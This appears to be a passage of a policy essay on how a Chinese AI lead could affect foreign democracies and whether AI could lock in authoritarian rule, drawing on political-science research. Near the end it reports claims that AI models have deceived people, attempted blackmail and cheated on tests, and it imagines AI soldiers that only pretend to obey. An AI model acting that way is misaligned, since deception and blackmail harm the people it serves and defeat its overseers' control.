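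These cases are the main problem with the sharp line *Current Affairs* draws between authoritarian and aggressive states, because the party is pursuing a domestic goal in other countries. Beijing's complaints about Australian newspapers, during the trade dispute that began in 2020, had the same purpose. Still, the party has sought to silence people who talk about China, and has shown little interest in how Sweden or Australia chooses its government.

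China's policy on foreign military bases is a clear case of an aim expanding with the means to pursue it. Its defence white paper in 2000 stated that China did not set up military bases in any foreign country. In 2017, with more citizens and investments abroad to protect, it opened one in Djibouti, in East Africa, a modest step by the standards of other great powers.

When China dominated East Asia, its rulers left some neighbours alone and absorbed others, much as rulers elsewhere did. Kang has long argued that the region was fairly peaceful when China was its strongest state, and in ChinaTalk's *Asia’s Great Power Wars* he describes Korea as stable and clearly separate from China, despite being much weaker. But the Ming dynasty occupied Vietnam for 20 years in the early fifteenth century, and the Qing conquered Tibet, Xinjiang and Mongolia.

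On balance, China's growth since 2000 is good evidence against the idea that countries automatically plan conquests as they become more powerful. It is much weaker evidence about how China would act with a lead of several years in superintelligence. Weiss and Taylor both think Beijing avoids global leadership partly because it would be such a burden. AI that could monitor foreign governments, run military operations and manage supplies would reduce that burden, so any reluctance based on it might disappear.

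Fear could matter even more. A secure lead might reassure Chinese leaders because they would no longer need to worry about American pressure, but a lead they expected to lose might tempt them to disarm or weaken the United States while they could. Fravel found that China was most likely to use force in territorial disputes when its position was getting worse, which suggests that a short lead might be more dangerous than a secure one.

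Xi is 73, and his successor might want something different. If China's lead in AI lasted for decades, it would pass to leaders whose aims nobody can study now.

### What each reading predicts

| | Taiwan | Rest of Asia | Europe and North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues: limited aims | Continued pressure, with force most likely if Taiwan moves towards formal independence | Disputes over existing claims, bullying, no conquest | Trade disputes and demands to stay out of Taiwan |
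| Weiss: safety for one-party rule | Much the same, since losing Taiwan would damage the party at home | Pressure on neighbours not to help any effort to weaken the party | Pressure on exiles, companies and universities, and weaker human rights rules |
| Doshi: displacing the United States | Unification as a step towards leading Asia | American troops leave and neighbours defer to Beijing | Divided alliances, lost influence and growing pressure to follow Beijing |

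Under any of these readings, a China with a large AI lead would probably try to settle the Taiwan question on its own terms. The readings differ most on Japan and South Korea. If Kang and colleagues are right, Beijing would have little reason, once it had Taiwan, to demand that American troops leave those countries. On Doshi's account, Beijing would make that demand fairly soon, though Japan and South Korea might respond by building nuclear weapons.

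For Europe and North America, the limited reading implies at most a setback. Weiss's reading adds a loss of free speech about China, which would be serious for exiles and academics but would leave elections and courts in place. On Doshi's reading, they could end up subordinate to China if American power collapsed and European countries had to deal with Beijing separately. Permanent loss would require Chinese leaders to decide that their own system could not be safe while liberal democracy survived anywhere. The party does fear liberal ideas. A 2013 internal circular known as Document No. 9 warned officials against promoting constitutional democracy, independent journalism and "universal values". But the circular aimed to keep those ideas out of China, and the easiest way to do that is censorship at home, which the party already has.

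## How earlier shifts of power changed other countries' political systems

A Chinese lead in AI could weaken democracy elsewhere even if Beijing did not want to export its political system. Governments copy countries that seem to be succeeding, and a weaker United States would have less money and fewer troops to support other democracies. Leading powers rose or fell abruptly several times in the twentieth century, which provides some evidence of how such changes affect other countries.

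### Shocks and waves

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argued in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) that democracy, fascism and communism spread in bursts, each following a hegemonic shock (the sudden rise or fall of a leading power). His book *Aftershocks* (2017) covers four shocks: the First World War, the Great Depression, the Second World War and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

In Gunitsky's account, a rising power can impose its own system by force, which is easier and seems more legitimate just after a great war. It can also use trade, aid and diplomatic support to reward foreign politicians who adopt its system. Sometimes other countries imitate it without any action on its part, because a crisis has shown that its government copes better than others. A declining power loses all three kinds of influence at once.

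To test the theory, Gunitsky used about 7,000 country-years (one country in one year) between 1900 and 2000. He measured the American share of the leading states' power with an index of military, industrial and population strength, and democracy on a scale from -10 to 10. He also allowed for each country's income, growth, political history and neighbours. Countries on average became more democratic after the American share rose and less democratic after the Soviet share rose. According to *Robustness Checks*, an appendix to the article, the American result held in five of six versions of the test when he measured power by GDP instead. The evidence for the Nazi Germany result is weaker, because it rests on about 520 country-years and the result is statistically significant in only one of the appendix's two versions, the one that averages changes in power over five years.

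The average effect is small. The estimates imply that if the American share of power rose by ten percentage points in a single year, the average country would gain about a quarter of a point on the 21-point scale. That average could combine many countries that did not change with a few that changed completely.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. American power has the same value for every country in a given year, so the 7,000 country-years contain only about 100 separate values for it. Gunitsky's margins of error allow for similarity within one country over time, but not for the way a war affects many countries in the same year, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are.

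### The four waves

The wave of democratisation after 1918 came mostly from imitation. The democracies had won the war, and the empires that lost it had broken up. By 1920 more than two-fifths of sovereign countries were democracies, as Carles Boix calculates in *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011). But the United States did little to support the new democracies, and most of them soon failed. Gunitsky compares such a wave to a stock market bubble, because in the excitement democracy spreads to countries that lack the wealth or political experience to sustain it.

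In the 1930s the Depression discredited the United States, while Germany's economy recovered quickly under Hitler. Germany encouraged sympathetic movements abroad and expanded its trade before it turned to conquest. The timing only partly fits the theory. *Why does Democratization Occur in Waves*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, dates the decline in the share of democracies from 1920. Italy, Poland and Lithuania had all stopped being democracies by the end of 1926, when Germany still was one. Gunitsky counts those early failures as part of the collapse of the previous wave.

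The older democracies of north-western Europe did not vote for fascism. Daniel Treisman's *Is democracy in danger* (2021) lists Czechoslovakia in 1938 and Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Norway in 1940 among the democracies that ended through invasion. France is a partial exception, because after its army's defeat parliament voted by 569 to 80 to give full powers to Marshal Pétain, whose authoritarian regime had plenty of French support. Britain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which Germany did not conquer, stayed democratic.

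After 1945 the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on most of the countries its army had occupied. Further west, Soviet prestige was high and communist parties were large. The French party won 28% of the vote in November 1946, and the Italian party and its allies won 31% in 1948, but neither took power. The United States was paying for Western Europe's recovery through the Marshall Plan, so voters and politicians had strong reasons to stay on its side. Even Finland, which deferred to Moscow, kept its elections.

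The democratic wave of 1989 began when Soviet leaders stopped using force to keep communist governments in power. The loss of Soviet support also weakened dictators in Africa. By 2000 almost two-thirds of the world's countries were democracies, although some of the African democracies did not last.

### Objections to the theory

In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, a symposium organised by the scholarly network H-Diplo, Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) praised Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* but found several problems in it. Two contributors, David Edelstein and Kyle Lascurettes, asked whether domestic reforms might cause shocks as well as result from them. The Soviet case suggests that they can. On the index Gunitsky uses, Soviet power was greater than American power in the mid-1980s and had fallen only slightly by 1988. It fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments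 had started to collapse. Lascurettes argued that their collapse helped cause the fall in Soviet power. Gunitsky conceded that Soviet reforms caused the shock, but replied that Soviet decline still changed many other countries.

Lascurettes also doubts that a world war and an economic crisis are the same kind of event. Four events that differ this much are too few to establish a general law. Democracy can also spread without a shock. Gunitsky himself classified thirteen democratic waves in *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018) and traced some to links between countries rather than to changes among the great powers.

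Edelstein suggests that nuclear weapons may make the next transfer of power gradual, with no obvious winner for other countries to copy. China's rise has been gradual so far, and democracy has not collapsed as it did between the world wars. According to Treisman, the share of countries rated as democracies on the Polity index, which Gunitsky used, rose from 51% in 2000 to 61% in 2018. But Freedom House rated 47% of countries "free" in 2007 and 42% in 2020, and V-Dem, a research project that also rates political systems, counted 56% as democracies in 2010 and 52% in 2020. Gunitsky's theory is about abrupt changes, and a sudden Chinese lead in powerful AI would be one. China's gradual rise since 2000 is therefore weak evidence about the effects of such a lead.

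The book also does not explain why some rising powers promote their own system and others don't. Gunitsky's rough answer, in his reply, is that it depends on how threatened the power feels and how free it is to act. After 1918 the United States faced no serious threat and had limited freedom to act in Europe, so it did little there. After 1945 it had a dangerous rival and more freedom to act, and it intervened heavily. By the same logic, China would have less reason to change other countries' political systems if its AI lead were secure than if it expected rivals to catch up. This fits Fravel's finding about China's territorial disputes.

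### Governments imposed by force

In *Forced to Be Free*, Jonathan Monten and Alexander Downes studied 70 twentieth-century cases in which foreigners replaced another country's government. Their 2013 summary, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that the targets became, on average, little more democratic than similar countries that foreigners had left alone. Whether the intervening country was itself a democracy made no difference on average. Removing a leader without building new institutions worked worst, while the successes, such as West Germany and Japan after 1945, were mostly in countries that already had industrial economies, few ethnic divisions or some experience of elected government.

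Downes and Monten asked whether outsiders can create democracies. Destroying one may be easier, because a new democracy needs the losers of elections to accept defeat, whereas a new dictator mainly needs soldiers and police who will obey. US-backed coups brought dictators to power in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, and Chile's dictatorship lasted until 1990. All three countries were much poorer than Western states are now, and Downes and Monten note that weak or poor states are the most vulnerable to this kind of intervention.

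The country that intervenes often gains little. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) examined two centuries of cases and found that imposing a new government makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and doesn't reduce the chance of later conflict between the two countries. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke) found that imposing a government harms relations between the two countries more often than it improves them. These findings would give a Chinese government good reason to prefer a frightened elected government in Tokyo or Rome to a puppet.

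Some imposed governments do last. The Soviet Union kept communists in power in Eastern Europe for four decades, and sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when their hold weakened. Most of those governments fell within months in 1989, once it was clear that Soviet troops would not save them. The Allies reversed Germany's conquests of 1940, and Downes and Monten point out that France, Belgium and the Netherlands then returned to their pre-war democratic systems. In both cases the imposed system lasted about as long as its sponsor was able and willing to fight for it.

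Democracies also rarely end through invasion. Treisman compared three datasets, and in each, civil war and invasion together account for at most a tenth of democratic breakdowns. None of the invasions on his list happened after 1940. To end a democracy this way in Western Europe or North America, China would have to occupy countries that have nuclear weapons or allies with them, so it would face the full difficulty of disarming nuclear-armed states.

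### Patronage and the promotion of autocracy

Boix gives two reasons why an authoritarian power would want dictators as clients. In a democratic client, the opposition might win an election and abandon the alliance, and a free country nearby might encourage democrats in the authoritarian power itself. The second reason resembles Jessica Chen Weiss's view that the Chinese Communist Party's fear for its survival shapes China's foreign policy.

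The Holy Alliance of Russia, Austria and Prussia acted on such fears after Napoleon's defeat. In 1820 its members agreed to reverse revolutions, by force if necessary, and over the next three decades they put down liberal revolts in Naples, Piedmont, Poland and Hungary. They did not stop Belgium from becoming a liberal state, because Britain intervened to protect it. This is the clearest historical case of authoritarian powers suppressing freedom abroad mainly to protect their own regimes, and it shows that defensive motives can lead to a lot of aggression.

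Boix used data from the early nineteenth century to 2000 to test how such international orders affect the link between wealth and democracy. Higher numbers in the table mean that richer countries were more democratic, or that wealth did more to keep democracies from breaking down.

| International order | Period | Link between income and democracy | Protection against breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
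| All great powers democratic | 1918–32 and 1991–2000 | 0.172 | 0.060 |
| Democratic and authoritarian blocs | 1933–90 | 0.104 | 0.055 |
| Alliances that mix both systems | 1849–1917 | 0.081 | 0.024 |
| Authoritarian powers dominant | 1800–48 | -0.027 | -0.027 |

Wealth protected existing democracies almost as well in a divided world as in one that democracies led. That is encouraging for the West if China and the United States stay roughly equal in AI. The last row provides almost no evidence about how Canada or Denmark would fare under Chinese dominance, even though it seems to suggest that wealth might protect nobody if China had the sole lead. The row describes a time when the only democracies were some Swiss cantons and several American states, and every country was poor by modern standards.

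Poorer countries suffered more when the Cold War divided the world. Soviet occupation lowered a country's democracy score by almost a fifth of the full scale. The United States often supported friendly dictators in Latin America, Africa and Asia because it feared that an elected government would give way to a revolutionary one. A long AI rivalry could have the same effect, because the United States might again decide that having allies mattered more than whether they were democratic.

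Russia and China have had more success protecting dictators than creating them. *A Rally for Democracy* (2025) mentions Russia's support for the rulers of Belarus and Kazakhstan, and China's for those of Myanmar, Laos and North Korea. These rulers already controlled the police and army and wanted outside help. Chinese surveillance exports seem to follow the same pattern, with no sign that they have harmed mature democracies.

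Attempts to push a country away from democracy have often backfired. After Russia interfered in Ukrainian politics for years and then invaded, Ukrainians' support for democracy rose sharply. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before the island's first direct presidential election in 1996, but the candidate Beijing most wanted to lose won with 54% of the vote. In Hong Kong, Beijing is sovereign and could impose its will directly. It imposed a national security law in 2020, and within about a year most leading opposition politicians were in jail, in exile or out of politics.

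Gunitsky wrote in 2019 that China had been "largely non-proselytizing", preferring business partnerships to spreading its system. Judging by other rising powers, he doubted this would last. But he also accepts that great powers have often failed to draw other countries into their camps.

### Why rich democracies last

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that no democracy fell while its income per head was above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. That figure is in 1985 dollars and would be roughly $18,000 today. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level. Of 69 poorer democracies, 39 fell. A democracy with income per head below $1,000 had a one in eight chance of collapsing each year.

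Even if every year counted as an independent trial, zero failures in 736 years would be consistent with a true risk as high as 0.4% a year, which would add up to about 18% over half a century. Later evidence has been mostly reassuring. Treisman reported in an article for Good Authority, a political science website, that no democracy had failed with an income above $22,000 per head or after surviving for 65 years. France comes close to being an exception to the second pattern, because the republic that fell in 1940 dated from 1870.

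Some fairly rich countries may be exceptions. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay based on data from 1920 to 2019, expects affluent democracies to last but names Turkey as an outlier. V-Dem reclassified Hungary as an "electoral autocracy" in 2020, although Polity had given it its highest score two years earlier. Scholars also disagree about the United States. Treisman's *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy* (2023) put the probability of a breakdown there extremely low, while *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that the recent decline was predictable. These cases have mainly domestic causes.

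None of this evidence shows how a rich democracy fares against a dominant authoritarian power. Przeworski and Limongi deliberately left out each country's position in the world and the influence of ideas from abroad. Their data begin in 1950, after Germany had conquered much of democratic Europe and communists had taken over Czechoslovakia. After that, most of the rich democracies were allies of the United States, the strongest country in the world. The 736 years therefore can't show what happens to rich democracies if the strongest country is hostile and their protector has fallen behind.

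Przeworski and Limongi's explanation also concerns rivals within a country. In a rich society, a group that seizes power gains less from taking everyone else's share because it is already comfortable, and a violent struggle destroys more wealth than in a poor one. Foreign rulers might calculate differently because they don't have to live with the damage. Wealth should still help a country resist outside pressure, because it pays for armies, alternative suppliers and independent newspapers. A foreign power that needs local allies should also find them harder to recruit, since few people in a rich democracy have much to gain from ending it. But Germany still conquered Belgium and Norway in 1940, when both were among the richer countries.

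### Imitation and the reaction against it

People in democracies would have to admire China's success before they wanted to copy its political system. *A Rally for Democracy* reports that a majority of people in liberal democracies viewed Russia and China favourably in about 2012, but that opinion had become much more negative by 2022. Opinion in India, Indonesia and Nigeria hardly changed.

The researchers studied one threat almost as it happened. In February 2022 the Pew Research Center was surveying people in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The researchers compared 648 interviews from before the invasion with 7,095 from after it. Ratings of Russia and of Vladimir Putin fell by about half a point on a four-point scale. Confidence in Western leaders rose, even outside their own countries, and people attached more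 importance to voting. Opinion of China also fell in the main analysis, although China had not taken part in the invasion.

They then looked at 55 countries between 2014 and 2023. People who were satisfied with democracy at home had become more favourable to other democracies and more hostile to Russia and China. Dissatisfied people were more open to authoritarian powers.

This is good evidence that authoritarian aggression makes people in democracies dislike the aggressor. It is weaker evidence about their attachment to democracy itself, because most of the questions were about foreign countries and leaders. A voter can detest Xi Jinping and still support a politician who wants to weaken the courts. The researchers also say that democratic norms were declining in established democracies over the same period.

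The study also measured reactions to a threat, whereas the imitators Gunitsky describes respond to success. Russia's invasion was brutal and went badly, so few foreigners had much to admire. Germany's recovery in the 1930s had a different effect because it seemed to show that dictatorship could end mass unemployment. If AI made China visibly richer and healthier while Western economies stagnated, more voters might become dissatisfied, and they might take more interest in the Chinese system.

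The Soviet space programme is a partial precedent. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, it seemed to have overtaken the United States in an important technology. Many newly independent countries were already borrowing its methods of economic planning. Western governments spent more on science and kept their political systems. The Soviet lead was short and narrow, so it tested those systems only mildly. But it shows that people can envy a rival's technology without wanting its government, and with AI they could often buy or copy the technology.

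### Which democracies are most exposed

Taiwan is the most exposed democracy, because Beijing claims it and could try to occupy it. Its wealth would not protect it against an army, just as Norway's did not. Japan and South Korea are also rich, and China claims neither country, but both rely on American protection. Both would probably keep holding elections unless China occupied them, although their foreign policies might not stay independent.

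The Baltic states have more to fear from Russia than from China. They would be in danger if a Chinese lead in AI weakened American protection and China shared its best military AI with Russia. The formerly communist members of the European Union are now well above Przeworski and Limongi's income threshold, but their democracies are less than 40 years old. If Treisman's finding about age holds, they are less secure than Sweden or the Netherlands. They also have less money than Germany or France to resist economic pressure. Spain, Portugal and Greece, which became democracies in the 1970s, fall in between.

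The United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand are the least exposed, followed by the older democracies of western and northern Europe. These countries are rich, far from China and used to changing governments by election. No country like them has become a dictatorship because a foreign dictatorship was doing well. When a foreign power did end democracy in such a country, its army invaded first.

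Powerful AI could make this history a poor guide. A sudden Chinese lead might be a larger shock than any in Gunitsky's data, and imitation, patronage and force might all favour China at once. Occupation might need far fewer soldiers and officials, in which case the findings about how often imposed governments bring civil war would apply less. Wealth might protect democracies less if AI did most of the work, because rulers could run a rich economy without their citizens' cooperation.

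The earlier cases are least helpful for judging how long the damage would last, because each time there were strong democracies outside the authoritarian bloc. The Allies destroyed the fascist governments that Germany had imposed, and Eastern Europe's communist governments fell after a Soviet leader, under pressure from richer rivals, stopped defending them. If China were so far ahead that no rival could challenge it, a country that lost its democracy would have nobody to rescue it and might have to wait for China's leaders to change their minds.

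## Whether AI could make authoritarian rule permanent

Francisco Franco ruled Spain as a dictator for 36 years, until his death in 1975. Three years later, Spaniards voted for a democratic constitution. Nothing could restore the lives his regime had taken, but later generations got their freedom back. Under lock-in, there would be no way to remove the rulers, so every later generation would lose its freedom too, and the disaster would be irrecoverable.

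In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives a reason to fear permanent authoritarian rule even if Western values aren't the best. He says he believes in freedom because "I don't know what the right values are", and because free societies can find and correct their errors. A regime that nobody could remove might keep its errors for as long as it lasted.

### How dictatorships have ended

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the rules that decide the group from which leaders come, so one regime can have many leaders. China has had the same regime since 1949. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in dictatorships led to democracy. The regime survived more than half of these changes, and when it fell, another dictatorship replaced it slightly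 more than half the time.

The three political scientists later sorted the endings by type in *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), a chapter of their book *How Dictatorships Work*.

| How the regime ended | Share of endings | Whose cooperation it took |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 35% | A few officers, whose soldiers obeyed them |
| Election that the regime's side lost | 26% | About half the adult population, at little risk to each voter |
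| Popular uprising | 17% | Large, mostly unarmed crowds |
| Insurgency | 8% | Many fighters, sometimes for years |
| Change of rules by insiders | 8% | The ruling group itself |
| Foreign intervention | 4% | Another country's army |
| Break-up or absorption of the state | 2% | Varied |

AI could probably help dictators most by preventing coups. Plotters have to recruit each other in secret, and about half of all coup attempts already fail. A system that read officers' messages and tracked their movements could uncover many plots early, and armed drones that obeyed only the ruler might defeat the rest. Dictators already seek this kind of loyalty by recruiting armed units from their own ethnic group, party or home region. Rulers with such a force had less to fear from angry generals, and Geddes and colleagues found that they had an almost 10% chance of starting to interfere with army promotions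 in a given year, against just over 5% for other rulers.

Coups were becoming rarer before AI could have had any effect. They removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s but under 10% in the decade to 2012, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. The share removed by revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War.

An uprising grows when people see that others are willing to join it. Most opponents of a stable dictatorship keep quiet, so the regime looks popular until a few protests go unpunished and many more people dare to speak. AI could help the police find organisers before a crowd forms, and help censors hide the first protest from everyone else. It would also make it harder for insurgents to hide and communicate. But surveillance is much less useful once a million people are in the streets, because the government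 already knows who its opponents are and needs people willing to shoot them.

AI could stop rulers from losing power by mistake, though no technology can stop a ruling group from giving up power if it wants to. In 1988 Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, held a referendum on extending his rule and lost it with about 44% of the vote. With an AI that could gauge opinion from private conversations, he might have known not to hold it. The CCP doesn't allow competitive national elections, so its leaders could lose power this way only if they first decided to change the rules.

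Foreign armies have ended few regimes since 1946, and China's nuclear weapons already make an invasion very unlikely.

A leader's death rarely brings down a dictatorship. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 cases of dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when dictators left office in other ways. Assassinations seem to be different. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful attempts on leaders since 1875 with failed ones, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Killing an autocrat led, on average, to a lasting move towards democracy. Perhaps a ruling group can prepare for a death from old age but not for a sudden one. AI could help by protecting the ruler from assassination and by helping the group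 agree on a successor.

### Why insiders desert

Splits within the ruling group do not have their own row in the table because they lie behind several of the others. Geddes and colleagues describe an insider's choice with a formula. In a slightly simplified form, an insider deserts the regime if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L* < *t*(1 − *p*)*N* − *pC*

Here *p* is the chance that the regime survives, and *S* is what a loyal insider can expect if it does. If the regime falls, *L* is what a former loyalist can expect under the next one, and *N* is what an early deserter can expect. *t* is the chance that the next regime turns out as the deserter hopes, and *C* is what someone loses by having opposed a regime that survives.

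Suppose that *S* is 10, *L* is 4, *N* is 15, *C* is 20 and *t* is 0.8. The insider then deserts only if the regime's chance of survival, *p*, is below 21%. If the punishment, *C*, doubles to 40, that threshold falls to 14%. AI surveillance could raise *C* by catching more deserters, and it could raise *p* by making the regime look unbeatable. If everyone is certain that the regime will survive, nobody has a selfish reason to desert it. But the same logic makes regimes brittle, because when a few insiders lose confidence and leave, *p* falls for everyone else and more follow.

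### How much safer is permanent?

If AI blocked every coup, uprising and insurgency but changed nothing else, it would remove the causes of 60% of past regime endings. The yearly risk of collapse would fall to 40% of its old level, and regimes would last two and a half times as long. The median regime in Geddes and colleagues' data lasted 14 years, so the new median would be about 35 years.

Even fairly durable regimes such as monarchies have been far from permanent. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07%. Monarchies ended at a rate of about 2% a year, almost 30 times as high.

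This calculation could be too cautious, because the routes are connected. Many rulers hold elections or share power because they fear a revolt, so a ruler with no such fear might never take those risks. But opponents who could no longer organise a revolt might put more effort into the remaining routes. AI that enriched a country would also help its rulers stay in power, even if they never used it for repression. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, studied more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds since 1789 and found that poverty and weak growth made collapse more likely.

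Djuve and colleagues begin their paper with "All political regimes eventually die". But every regime they studied depended on large numbers of people to carry out its orders.

### Replacing people who can refuse

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past thousands of armed police and soldiers. The local commanders let them pass, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open.

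In spring 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party imprisoned him and sent in other commanders, whose troops killed hundreds of civilians, possibly many more. Human conscience is therefore an unreliable protection, but a ruler can never be sure in advance that enough people will obey.

Amodei argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". AI would have no such limits. He imagines drones that follow every citizen, and systems that read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. An AI companion that someone had used for years might also persuade them to be loyal to the government. Amodei thinks such a regime would be extremely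 difficult to reform or overthrow.

Aschenbrenner goes further, because he assumes superintelligence. In his account, a single leader controls millions of robots that police the population, near-perfect lie detectors that find the disloyal, and an army that is "perfectly obedient". He concludes that superintelligence could remove almost every threat that has ended dictatorships.

AI could replace informers much sooner than soldiers. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people in the country. Software can already do a lot of their work by sorting through messages, camera footage and payments. But arresting a crowd requires a physical presence, so to replace police and soldiers a government would need to build huge numbers of robots, keep them running and trust them in confused situations on the street.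 Until then it would still need police and soldiers, though fewer of them, and it could afford to pay a smaller force better and choose its members more carefully.

Rulers also need people to work. Strikes in Polish shipyards in 1980 forced a communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which won an election nine years later. If machines did most of the work, a strike would put much less pressure on the government.

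### What facial recognition has done in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who studied China's surveillance exports, have also tested whether the technology prevents protest within China. *AI-tocracy* (2023) combined records of unrest, police purchases and new software from Chinese facial recognition firms. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog.

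After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition AI, mostly in the next three months, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it. Places with a lot of unrest might have differed in other ways, such as having faster economic growth. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using only unrest predicted from the local weather, which affects how likely people are to gather outdoors, and got similar results.

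Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing protest in places with more and less AI would not show whether the purchases worked. The researchers instead compared levels of unrest when the weather favoured protest. The same kind of weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference, which suggests that wealth or general enthusiasm for technology doesn't explain the result.

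Police forces that bought more AI technology later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of their new hires worked at desks. This is some of the best evidence that AI is already replacing human enforcers, though only a few.

Firms also benefited from these contracts. Within two years of a first police contract that followed local unrest, a firm was producing about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. The firm's chance of starting to export tripled, and the economists found no sign that other AI firms lost out. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can support each other, because a government seeking control pays for better technology. This weakens the hope that a repressive China will necessarily be bad at AI.

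The study is good evidence that AI helps the party contain local protest. However, its unrest data come from news reports, and places with better surveillance may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. A larger problem for any argument about permanence is that the technology reduced protests without ending them. Most Chinese protests concern local grievances, such as unpaid wages, rather than the party's right to rule. The data cover only a few years, with no banking collapse, lost war or succession crisis. The economists say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

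A harder test came in November 2022, after the study period, when crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against the zero-Covid policy. Some people in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down. Cameras did not stop the crowds from gathering, but the police later traced many of the protesters, apparently using phone data, and the protests had died down by the time the party dropped the policy in December.

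### The theory of lock-in

Before anyone had built powerful AI, the economist Bryan Caplan asked how a totalitarian regime might last in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Such regimes try to control almost every part of life, as Stalin's and Mao's did, but none has kept this up for long. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years before losing a war, and the Soviet Union and China both became much less harsh after Stalin and Mao died. In a passage he had already posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether these short lives were "inherent or accidental". If they were accidental, later rulers could learn from earlier regimes' failures.

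Caplan thought that whether a regime stayed totalitarian depended mainly on succession. Stalin's and Mao's successors kept one-party rule but gave up much of the terror, so a regime that wanted to stay totalitarian would have to choose leaders who would keep using it. He expected technology to help, for instance through tests that revealed a candidate's real beliefs or medicine that kept a ruler alive for much longer. The CCP survived Mao's death, which fits the finding that regimes usually survive the death of a leader, but it changed how it treated people. A party could therefore rule China for centuries without keeping it as repressive as it was in 1966, or as it is now.

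Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that, of all the dangers in the book containing his chapter, including his own subject, only nuclear war gave him pause. He still thought unlikely catastrophes deserved study when they could harm billions of people.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI as capable as humans would make it technically possible to keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years. The institution would have to preserve its goals, carry them out and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

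Preserving goals is the easiest part, because computers can copy information almost perfectly. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of being corrupted between checks. If the institution restores each bit to the value that at least two copies share, an error survives only when the same bit is corrupted in at least two copies. The chance of that is about three in a trillion per bit, and extra copies reduce it further.

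Writing down an institution's goals is not enough to preserve them, since later officials can reinterpret them, as Chinese leaders have done with socialism. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could store an AI that understands what the founders meant. Later systems could consult it on how to apply the goals to new circumstances. If those systems began to drift from the goals, the institution could compare them with the original AI and replace them. An AI need not age, so the institution would never have to hand power to a new generation with different ideas.

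Automated police and soldiers would then enforce the goals. They would deal with rebellion much as Aschenbrenner describes, and copies in many places would protect the institution from natural disasters. Foreign intervention is the hardest source of instability to remove, so the theory works best if the institution already has the support of most of the world's military and economic power, or faces no rival strong enough to attack it.

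This argument is about what is possible and doesn't show that anyone would do it. A ruler would have to decide to bind all later leaders, including those who might find the old goals foolish. The CCP has survived partly by changing its doctrine. After 1978 it allowed private business, and in 2002 it formally opened its membership to entrepreneurs, which Mao would have rejected. If the party locked in its current doctrine, it would give up this ability to adapt, which is one of its main strengths.

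### What could still bring the regime down

The ruler might fail to control the AI. Amodei reports that AI models have deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated on tests, and he describes training them as "more an art than a science". A robot army that misunderstood its orders, or only pretended to accept them, would be more dangerous to a dictator than discontented conscripts. This is a strong objection to the idea that the CCP would rule for ever, but people who lost their dictator to an uncontrollable AI would not become free as a result.

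Even if the AI obeyed perfectly, somebody would have to give it orders, maintain it and hold its passwords. These people could become as dangerous to a ruler as generals are now. When Mao died in September 1976, his widow and three allies expected to keep great influence, but less than a month later rival leaders arrested them with the help of Wang Dongxing, who commanded Mao's bodyguards. Rulers can also lose much of their control over the forces they nominally command. According to Geddes and colleagues, Mao had little influence over army promotions from 1955 until he purged the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959.

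Dividing control of the AI among several people would make it harder for any one of them to seize power, but they could quarrel or refuse to cooperate. If a single leader held all the control, that leader's death or illness would leave a dangerous gap. The record suggests that concentrating power is a real danger to a regime. Geddes and colleagues found that party-led dictatorships tend not to last as long when one person accumulates power at the expense of colleagues. China moved in that direction in 2018, when it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. The only way to avoid both problems completely would be to let the AI manage the succession, which would require the ruler to trust it completely.

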